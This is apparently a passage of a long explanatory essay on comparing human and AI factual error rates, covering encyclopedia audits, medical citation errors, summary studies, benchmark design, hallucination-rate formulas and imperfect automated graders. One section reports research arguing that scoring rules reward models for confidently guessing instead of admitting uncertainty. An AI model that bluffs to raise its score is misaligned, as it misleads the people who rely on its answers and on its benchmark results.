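Hiding the source from reviewers is a good reason to trust the comparison between the two encyclopedias, though a weaker one if the excerpts left out more of Britannica's articles than of Wikipedia's. It doesn't show that 2.9 errors per article is correct, because reviewers who were too strict with both would have inflated both counts. Reagle, in *Nature’s Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, found that articles on the same topic tended to have similar numbers of errors in both encyclopedias (a correlation of 0.574). This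 may be because some topics are harder to write about, or because some reviewers were pickier. If Britannica was right about every point it disputed, at least 62 of the 123 errors remain, or about 1.5 per article.

### Quotation errors in medical papers

In research on how scientists cite other papers, a "quotation" is any claim with a citation, whether or not it repeats the source's words, and a quotation error is a claim that the cited source doesn't support. An early study describes a major error in which authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. In a minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

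*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined the results of 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and lowered the estimates to 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones.

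The new estimate was lower because the method had changed, not because medical authors had become more careful. Papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, but many of the studies reported only how many references they had checked. For those studies, the update estimated the number of quotations and divided the number of errors by that instead. A study that found 25 errors in 100 references would have an error rate of 25% by the old method and 16% by the new one, because 100 references correspond to about 156 quotations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 estimate this way, it fell to 17.0%, almost exactly the new figure. They found no sign of improvement since the 1980s.

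In these studies, usually two researchers independently checked claims against the cited sources, and they agreed with each other fairly well. But the rate in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%, so 16.9% isn't a safe estimate for any particular journal. Like the rates for WikiCrow and Wikipedia, 16.9% also isn't the share of claims that are false. Many of the studies counted citing a review article instead of the original research as an error.

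### Human and model summaries of the same texts

Nobody gave a model the same assignments as Maier's reporters or Britannica's authors, so we can't tell from their error rates whether a model would have done better. Comparing summaries is fairer because people and models can work from the same text.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The texts came from five collections that already had human summaries: Chinese web novels, scientific papers with news articles about them, groups of news stories about the same event, talks about research papers, and European Union laws in 24 languages. Professionals, subject experts and crowd workers wrote the 11,499 human summaries.

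Liu and colleagues measured factuality with SAFE and three similar automatic methods, which looked for evidence for each claim in the original text and on the web. The score is roughly the share of claims that the evidence supports. Human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries on all four methods, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, which means about 4 to 13 fewer unsupported claims per 100.

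The agreement between the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.4 did the checking in all of them and could have made the same mistakes each time. If it favoured its own writing, as models often do, its summaries would have looked more accurate relative to the human ones. But many of the human summaries were already online, so GPT-5.4 might have found the summary it was checking, or a copy, in a web search and counted it as supporting evidence, which would have made the human summaries look more accurate.

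Liu and colleagues then repeated the test without the web, counting a claim as correct only if the original text supported it. A summary could no longer be used as evidence for itself, and people still scored higher on four of the five collections.

| Original texts | Claims supported by the original, human summaries | Claims supported by the original, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 84.3% | 78.0% |
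| Groups of news stories | 81.6% | 75.1% |
| Research talks | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| EU laws | 85.0% | 78.7% |
| Scientific papers (SciNews) | 68.9% | 74.1% |

All five models beat people on SciNews, the collection of scientific papers. When Liu and colleagues allowed evidence from the web again, the human score rose to about its level on the other four collections, and people beat the models.

The human summaries in SciNews are news articles for general readers. Someone who writes about a new diabetes drug for the public will probably explain what insulin does, which was unnecessary in the scientific paper. The explanation is true, but a checker who looks only at the paper will find no support for it. The models kept closer to the paper, so checking against the paper alone lowered their scores less.

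An example with invented figures shows how the rule can reverse the result. A journalist and a model each summarize the same paper in 20 claims.

| | Journalist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims taken correctly from the paper | 14 | 15 |
| True background from elsewhere | 5 | 2 |
| False claims | 1 | 3 |
| *Score when only the paper counts* | *70%* | *75%* |
| *Score when outside evidence counts too* | *95%* | *85%* |

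The model scores better under the first rule, even though it made three times as many false claims. The first rule measures faithfulness and the second measures factuality, so the second is better for comparing how often people and models tell readers something false.

Some earlier studies had found that models' summaries were more consistent with the facts than human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because those studies checked claims only against the original text. That may be part of the reason, but it probably isn't all of it. In their own data, this way of checking changed whether models or people came out ahead on only one of five collections, and the earlier studies also used different human summaries and older models.

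Human readers gave similar verdicts. Crowd workers who didn't know who had written each summary rated the human ones more faithful and informative, but GPT-5.4's and Claude's more coherent. Liu and colleagues also paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries. The writers had up to two hours for each, which is generous, and couldn't use AI. Readers rated these summaries ahead of the models' for faithfulness by an even wider margin than the published ones.

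People's lead over models may also depend on the length of the paper being summarized. When models rated the SciNews summaries for faithfulness on a five-point scale, human-written summaries scored 0.26 points higher than model-written ones for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest third. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may have closed some of the gap.

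### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary with no invented facts can still mislead by making a finding sound more general than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this problem. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped a limit on whom it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind among the people studied. ChatGPT's summary changed this to "does not significantly increase", as if it were true of coffee in general.

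To compare language models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of containing such conclusions were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries.

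An odds ratio of 4.85 overstates how many times more often the models generalised than the experts. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of the models' summaries. The models would then have generalised less than three times as often as the experts, not nearly five times, though the difference is still large.

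Peters and Chin-Yee collected the last summaries in March 2025, so the models they tested are old. Results varied widely between models. Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not generalise significantly more than the abstracts themselves, though Peters and Chin-Yee didn't compare Claude with the human experts. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion.

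The human writers were also a strong comparison group, since they were experts writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so a comparison with them might have favoured the models. A generalised conclusion isn't necessarily false. Coffee may well have no such effect on most people, and the researchers didn't check whether the broader claims were justified. They measured faithfulness, so their result can't be added to a count of factual errors.

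### Mixed results from medical records

Models have done better than people in other comparisons. For example, WikiCrow did better than Wikipedia, and ChatGPT for Clinicians did better than doctors on HealthBench Professional. Studies of medical records have had more mixed results.

The closest result comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a 2025 study that used simulated patient records. Clinicians found 11 instances of inaccurate or invented information in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. In one of the 11, the AI wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse, when the doctor had done so because the patient tolerated the lower dose. The clinicians gave the AI's summary the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases, and often praised it for leaving out less.

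Doctors made fewer errors than two language models in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. The doctors' records contained 1.38 errors on average, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for a DeepSeek model. Most of the difference came from omissions. The averages for inaccurate and invented statements alone were 0.70 for doctors, 0.86 for GPT-5.1 and 0.94 for DeepSeek. GPT-5.1 made 67% more errors than the doctors when omissions are counted, but only 23% more when they are excluded. The doctors invented information about as often as the models did.

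Readers may also trust a model's work less than a person's when the two are about equally accurate. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. They gave the two sets similar scores for correctness but rated the model's as less complete. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

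### Which rates can be compared

The table brings together the main human error rates, including some from studies already described.

| Text or task | What counted as an error | People | Models on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| American newspaper stories | Factual error reported by a source | 48% of stories | Not tested |
| Britannica science articles | Error, omission or misleading statement reported by an expert | 2.9 per article | Not tested |
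| Wikipedia science articles | The same | 3.9 per article | Not tested |
| Medical papers | Cited source doesn't support the claim, according to researchers | 16.9% of quotations | Not tested |
| Encyclopedia articles on genes | Cited source doesn't support the statement, according to experts | 24.9% of statements (Wikipedia) | 13.5% (WikiCrow) |
| Summaries of five kinds of text | GPT-5.4 finds no support in the original | 15–31% of claims | 21–27% |
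| Records of poisoning patients | Inaccuracy, omission or invention | 1.4 per record | 2.3 (GPT-5.1), 2.6 (DeepSeek) |
| *TruthfulQA* questions | Answer marked false by the test's designers | 6% of answers | 42% (GPT-3) |
| Checking facts in model answers | Wrong verdict, according to DeepMind's researchers | At least 21% of facts | At least 7% (SAFE) |

Two rates in the same row are the safest to compare, because people and models did the same task and the same rule applied to both. The conditions may still differ. In *TruthfulQA*, for example, the human participant could search the web but GPT-3 couldn't.

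Comparing rates from different rows is much riskier. The newspapers' 48% is a share of whole stories, while the medical papers' 16.9% is a share of single claims. Converted to claims, the newspapers' rate might be about 2.5%, far lower than the medical papers' rate instead of far higher. That comparison would also be wrong, because Maier's sources were looking for false statements and the medical researchers were looking for bad citations.

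The rates for medical papers and for Wikipedia's gene articles are more comparable, since both measure the share of statements that the cited source didn't support. But different people judged each set, and they may not have been equally strict about small discrepancies. The summaries' 15–31% isn't a rate of false claims, because it includes true background information and any claims that GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected.

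These human error rates also can't be compared directly with a model's rate from a separate audit that used different standards and checkers. In the EBU and BBC study, 20% of chatbots' answers had a significant problem with accuracy, while Maier's sources found factual errors in 48% of newspaper stories. This doesn't show that chatbots are more accurate than newspapers, because the EBU and BBC counted only errors that could materially mislead a reader, while Maier's study counted a story as wrong even for a misspelled name. Maier's checkers also had first-hand knowledge of the events, and would probably have found errors in the chatbots' answers that the journalists assessing them missed.

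## How question choice and counting rules change the comparison

Even when a model and a person answer the same questions and one reliable checker marks both, either the evaluator's choice of questions or the way they count errors can change which one appears more accurate.

### Hard questions and ordinary ones

Suppose that a model gets 40% of hard questions and 1% of ordinary questions wrong, while a person gets 30% and 3% wrong. The person does better on a test made up entirely of hard questions. But if only 5% of the questions are hard, the overall error rates are:

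- **Model:** 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 3.0%
- **Person:** 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 4.4%

The model now makes fewer errors, although neither of them has become any better or worse at answering either kind of question.

| Share of hard questions | Model wrong | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| One in six | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Half | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| All | 40.0% | 30.0% |

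A reader who knows only that the person beat the model on the hard test can't tell which of the two would be wrong more often on her own questions. She needs the error rates of both on easy and hard questions, and a rough idea of whether more than one in six of her questions are hard.

The mix of questions also matters when comparing two models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses an exam called HLE-Diamond, in which half of the 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. The whole gap came from the knowledge questions, where they scored 58% and 50%. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, so they would have tied on an exam with only those questions.

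Questions that are hard for a model may be easy for a person, and test designers often choose questions that are hard for models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many errors to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has finished only the first stage of training, learning to predict text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A person may know her cousin's birthday even if nobody has ever put it online.

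### Tests built from models' failures

Confabulations, a test of whether models make things up when working from supplied documents, includes only questions on which at least one model made something up. This reduces the number of answers people have to check. Its designer warns readers not to treat the scores as typical hallucination rates. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, has a similar bias, because its question writers had to replace any question that a model answered correctly four times out of four.

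Choosing questions because one answerer got them wrong can make two equally accurate answerers look very different. Suppose a model and a person each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, including ten that both get wrong. If an evaluator keeps only the 50 questions the model got wrong, the model's error rate on the new test is 100% and the person's is 20%. Keeping the 50 the person got wrong instead would reverse those figures.

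Evaluators usually filter the questions with older models and then test newer ones, so the bias depends on how many mistakes the old and new models share. But researchers tested GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA* questions that they had selected partly based on its own mistakes.

Dropping questions that models have mastered also raises measured error rates. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, but Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 of them, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of the 40. A model that matched this score and solved the other 30 would get 84% on the full set. The 40-problem version is better for ranking the strongest models, but it overstates how often they fail at research-level physics problems in general.

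### Questions from real conversations

A more direct way to estimate everyday error rates is to check what models have told real users. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) checked 400 conversations of two exchanges each, taken from a public collection of a million. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4%).

Only 157 of the 251 contradicted known facts, which is 19.6% of all the exchanges. Most of the others didn't fit the request. For example, one user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described their effects instead. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and involve 25 models, so neither percentage is a good estimate for current models.

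Even when researchers sample real conversations, the hallucination rate they measure depends on which conversations they leave out. Ren and colleagues used only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and they removed groups of conversations that mainly involved writing stories or code. They also dropped conversations in which the collection's publishers had hidden personal names, which may have removed many questions about people. The hallucination rate reached 60% for mathematical problems and for questions about dates and times, so a sample with more of either would have had a higher overall rate.

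Nobody gave the same 800 requests to people. That comparison would be interesting because the requests came from users with their own reasons for asking, not from researchers looking for a model's weaknesses.

### From false claims to flawed answers

Once the evaluator has chosen the questions, the error rate still depends on whether the evaluator counts claims or whole answers. If each claim has probability *p* of being false, it has probability 1 − *p* of being true. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim in an answer doesn't make another more likely. All *n* claims in the answer are then true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the per-response error rate is:

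1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 97% of claims are true and each answer makes 20 claims, about 46% of answers contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46), assuming errors are independent.

Differences in answer length can therefore reverse a comparison. In the example below, a person gives much shorter answers than a model and gets more of her claims wrong.

| | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim |
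|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | 3% | 46% |
| Person | 5 | 5% | 23% |

The model is more accurate per claim, but twice as many of its answers contain an error. Someone who wants a single fact from the answer should care more about the per-claim rate, while someone who plans to paste the whole answer into a report should care more about the per-response rate. But the model's average answer contains about 19 true claims, while the person's contains fewer than five. To compare whole answers more fairly, an evaluator could ask both for the same amount of information.

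The per-claim error rate depends on how evaluators divide sentences into claims. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1876, won two Nobel Prizes" gets her birth year wrong, since she was born in 1867. One evaluator might count the sentence as a single false claim, and another might count one false claim and two true ones. Padding also lowers the rate. If one of an answer's 20 claims is false, its error rate is 5%, and adding 20 obvious truths reduces the rate to 2.5% without correcting the error.

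The formula usually gives too high a per-response rate because errors cluster. If a model confuses two scientists with the same name, it may get the birthplace, the university and the prizes wrong in one answer. The following relationship holds whether or not errors cluster:

share of answers with an error = average number of false claims per answer ÷ average number of false claims per flawed answer

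If each answer makes 20 claims and 3% of all claims are false, the average answer contains 0.6 false claims. The share of answers with an error then depends on how the false claims are distributed. It is 60% if every flawed answer contains exactly one false claim, 20% if every flawed answer contains three, and 3% if every flawed answer is entirely false.

In practice, hallucinations can cluster strongly within conversations. If they had been independent in the conversations that Ren and colleagues marked, about 53% would have contained at least one, but only 41% did. Some topics were harder and some models were worse, so a conversation with one hallucination was more likely to have another.

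In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found a similar pattern when they asked three AI tools about documents on the legal battle over TikTok. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained hallucinations, and those 12 averaged about three each. If the same number of hallucinations had been spread randomly across the answers, more than half the answers would have contained at least one. Most of the hallucinations were claims that the documents didn't support, such as a guess about a document's intended audience, so they are evidence about faithfulness to the documents rather than factual accuracy.

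Human errors cluster too. In Maier's follow-up study of newspapers, about half the stories had errors, with an average of just over two in each flawed story. If the same number of errors had been scattered at random across all the stories, about 65% would have had at least one.

### Questions that a model declines to answer

Evaluators also have to decide how to count "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the SimpleQA results of two small models. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other three.

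| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| *Wrong, as a share of questions answered* | *54%* | *76%* |

The older model, o4-mini, wins if only right answers count, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it has no chance if it says it doesn't know. A model that guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that always admits its uncertainty. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to guess. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school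 that admitting uncertainty can be worthwhile.

OpenAI's proposed remedy is to penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty in the main tests, not only in specialised hallucination tests. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a model that is right with probability *c* can expect *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) points from answering. This is positive only if *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% likely when the penalty is three points.

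Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers would change the ranking of OpenAI's two models. If each wrong answer lost *k* points, o4-mini would score 24 − 75*k* per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26*k*, so the newer model would rank higher if *k* were above about 0.04. With a penalty of one point, both scores would be negative, and a program that declined every question would beat both models with a score of zero. To choose the penalty, evaluators have to decide how useful an answer is and how harmful an error would be, so a pub quiz team would reasonably choose a much lower one than a pharmacist.

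### Hallucination rates that leave out correct answers

In June 2026, *Bigger models are not the way*, a widely discussed blog post on arrowtsx.dev, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It gave hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. These rates are easy to misread because they aren't shares of all questions or of all answers.

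They come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which a language model had written from academic and industry sources. The test's hallucination rate is:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

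This formula defines the hallucination rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer when it hasn't given the right one. The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is this rate multiplied by the share of questions it didn't get right.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 answered 46.6% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 35.9%. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives 25.1% and 28.1% for GLM-5.2. The shares of all questions that each got wrong are therefore:

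- **Opus 4.8:** (100% − 46.6%) × 35.9% ≈ 19%
- **GLM-5.2:** (100% − 25.1%) × 28.1% ≈ 21%

GLM-5.2 has a lower hallucination rate than Opus 4.8 but gave more wrong answers. It answered far fewer questions correctly, so it had many more opportunities to decline to answer, which made its hallucination rate look better.

The same calculation changes the comparison with GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. The last column below leaves out partly right answers.

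| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 25% | 28% | 21% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 gave about 1.8 times as many wrong answers as GLM-5.2, not three times as many. When GPT-5.5 answered, it was also more likely than GLM-5.2 to be right.

The hallucination rate is still useful for some purposes, such as showing which of two equally accurate models gives more wrong answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored 39% for accuracy in 2025, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, so they got about 39% and 49% of all questions wrong. In an online discussion of the blog post, started by oshrimpton (2026), one commenter pointed out that no model has information about events from after its training, so on those questions it matters most whether the model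 recognises that it lacks the answer. Another commenter suggested that even this use of the rate has a problem, because a strong model fails only on the hardest questions, where mistakes may also be hardest to notice. The rate therefore tests strong and weak models on different questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Opus 4.8 scored 27 and GLM-5.2 scored 4. Because each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the net score can stay the same even when a model's behaviour changes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had almost the same net score as its predecessor, Fable 5. The newer model attempted more questions, which raised both its percentage right and its percentage wrong by about 1.8 points.

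Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy. Net scores fell by two points on average, although the models hadn't changed. Opus 5.5 had the highest net score at the time, 48. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It gets about 12% of all questions wrong, but its hallucination rate is about 57% because that rate counts only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

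Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they get at most 4% of all questions wrong. But their net scores are no higher than 64, which means neither can be right on more than about two thirds of the questions. Fable 5.2 is better for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, and the Gemini models are better for someone who particularly wants to avoid false ones.

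A model that knows very little can also have a very low hallucination rate if it declines to answer almost every question. On the September leaderboard for the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The leaderboard doesn't include people, but they could do very well on this measure. A well-read person might get 5% of these specialist questions right and 5% wrong, and say "I don't know" to the other 90%. Her hallucination rate would be 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%, less than a tenth of Fable 5.2's. But half of her answers would be wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable 5.2's, and she could help with far fewer questions. A journalist could accurately report either that the best model hallucinates more than ten times as often as this person, or that her answers are nearly four times as likely to be wrong.

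### How many questions a comparison needs

Small differences between low error rates are hard to detect. A standard formula gives the number of independent claims that an evaluator must check on each side to tell error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 reflects two common conventions: a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the true rates are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference if they differ by the stated amount. Telling 2% from 3% takes 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.01², or about 3,800 claims each from the model and the person.

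Larger differences take far fewer claims or questions to detect. About 350 claims on each side are enough to tell 3% from 0.3%, the hypothetical rates for the model and the fact-checked magazine. Forlini reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would take only about 180 questions each to tell apart. But telling 3.0% from 4.4%, as in the example with few hard questions, would take about 2,800 on each side.

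Evaluators can use fewer questions if they give the model and the person the same ones, because questions that both get wrong don't affect the difference between their error rates. If the model gets 2% wrong, the person gets 3% wrong, and half of the model's errors are on questions the person also gets wrong, about 2,350 questions are enough to detect the difference.

The required number of claims rises again when errors cluster within answers. If a model has confused two scientists, ten false claims about the wrong one provide little more information than the first, so 190 answers with 20 claims each provide less information than the 3,800 independent claims needed to tell 2% from 3%. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* measures how strongly errors in the same answer go together, from 0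 for independent errors to 1 if all the claims are true or false together. With 20 claims per answer and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the evaluator needs about 11,000 claims, or 550 answers, from each side. In the conversations that Ren and colleagues marked, *ρ* was about 0.56 for the two exchanges, so their 800 exchanges provided only as much information as about 510 independent ones.

Researchers can easily get thousands of answers from a model, but getting that many from people is expensive. The 250 answers behind the human score for *TruthfulQA* were plenty to show that GPT-3 did much worse, but they would be far too few to distinguish a model that is wrong 2% of the time from a person who is wrong 3% of the time.

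## What happens when the fact-checker makes mistakes

The worked examples so far assumed a checker who is always right. Real checkers, whether people or software, approve some false claims and reject some true ones. This matters most when false claims are rare, because the checker's mistakes can then outnumber them.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of false claims that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of true claims that it passes. If *p* is the true error rate, the checker correctly flags *p* × Se of all claims and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp) of them. The error rate it reports is the sum:

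measured rate = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and that 20 of 1,000 claims are false. It flags 16 of the 20 false claims, but also 49 of the 980 true ones. It therefore reports an error rate of 6.5% instead of 2%, and only about a quarter of the claims it flags are false.

| True error rate | False claims flagged, per 1,000 | True claims flagged, per 1,000 | Measured error rate | Share of flags that are right |
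|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 6.5% | 25% |
| 4% | 32 | 48 | 8.0% | 40% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20.0% | 80% |

If a model is wrong 2% of the time and a person 4%, the person makes twice as many errors but appears to make only 1.2 times as many. Detecting the difference would take about 1,100 independent claims from each side with a perfect checker, but takes about 4,700 with this one.

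The same checker does well when the true error rate is 20%. Four in five of its flags are right, and its false alarms happen to cancel out the errors it misses, so the measured rate is correct. As errors become rarer, false alarms make up more of the measured rate. The checker would report a 5% error rate even for a text with no errors.

An evaluator who knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate:

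*p* = (measured rate − (1 − Sp)) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For a measured rate of 6.5%, this gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.75 = 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But it requires a precise estimate of specificity. If the checker's specificity were 94% instead of 95%, a measured rate of 6.5% would mean a true rate of 0.7%, and if it were 96%, the true rate would be 3.3%. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, the evaluator needs to test the checker on about 1,800 claims already known to be true.

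A checker's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. At a true error rate of 2%, the checker in the example judges 94.7% of claims correctly, but someone who approved every claim without reading it would judge 98% correctly.

If the checker is equally good at judging the model and the person, its mistakes shrink the gap between them but don't reverse it. They can reverse it if the checker's error rates differ between the two. Suppose the model is wrong 4% of the time and the person 2%, and the checker catches 80% of the errors in both. If it raises false alarms on 5% of the person's true claims but only 2% of the model's, it will report an error rate of 6.5% for the person and 5.1% for the model. The model then looks more accurate, although it is wrong twice as often.

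### How automated checkers go wrong

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested seven language models as checkers. Three small models had each answered 300 questions, and a person had marked all 900 answers as factually correct or not. The checkers received two versions of their instructions. The strict version told them to flag anything that a short reference answer didn't support. The factual version told them to flag only contradictions of the reference and specific claims that were false. The published counts give these rates for four of the checkers:

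| Checker | Sensitivity, strict | Specificity, strict | Sensitivity, factual | Specificity, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 24% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 49% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 57% | 35% | 95% |

With the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers by Mistral, one of the small models. These answers often contained true details that the reference left out. In a separate test of the strict instructions, removing such details reduced the false-alarm rate from 53% to 23%. A checker like this would favour a person who answers in five words over a model that adds true background.

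The factual instructions helped, but GPT-5.4 still flagged 27% of Mistral's correct answers as wrong, compared with 9% of those from another model, Gemma. When false-alarm rates differ this much between sources, the more accurate source can appear less accurate.

If Claude Opus 4.7 checked a set of answers of which 2% were false, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would report an error rate of about 12%. A third of these questions came from *TruthfulQA* and invite popular misconceptions, so it might do better on easier material. Some of its apparent false alarms may also be real errors in the answers that the person missed. A second person marked 300 of the answers and agreed well but not perfectly with the first (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

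Other researchers have also found more false alarms than missed errors. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini checked answers to *TruthfulQA* questions. It missed fewer than 1% of the answers that people had marked wrong, but flagged 8.5% of those they had marked right. Most of these false alarms were correct answers that were hedged or incomplete. *LEMON* (2026) checked an automated judge by hand and found that clear misses were rare and that most of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, the kind that distorts a low error rate most.

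### OpenAI's grader

OpenAI measures how often ChatGPT is wrong by using a language model with web access as the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, says people who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. A manual inspection of the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, much as DeepMind reported for SAFE.

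A 25% disagreement rate is high compared with the error rates the grader is supposed to measure. OpenAI reported that on real ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version and 12.9% of claims by GPT-4o were incorrect. Even if people had accepted every GPT-4o claim that the grader rejected, they would have disagreed with it on only 12.9% of claims. To reach 25%, they would also have had to reject about 14% of the claims that the grader accepted. So either people rejected many claims that the grader accepted, or OpenAI compared their judgments with the grader's on a sample with more errors than ordinary traffic. The system card doesn't give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so readers can't correct the published rates.

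A very low measured rate limits how many false alarms the grader can have raised. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5.2 a hallucination rate below 1% in five areas, including tax and law, when the model could search the web. The grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the true claims, so it was far more lenient than the checkers in Valjakka and colleagues' study. But it may have missed errors, and if it caught only half of them, the true rate could be almost 2%. The grader and the model both search the web, so they might also rely on the same mistaken page. OpenAI gave no new figure with this result for how often the grader agrees with people.

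OpenAI has since reported results on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. Errors are more common in these conversations, so the grader's flags are more likely to be right. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the results no longer estimate everyday accuracy.

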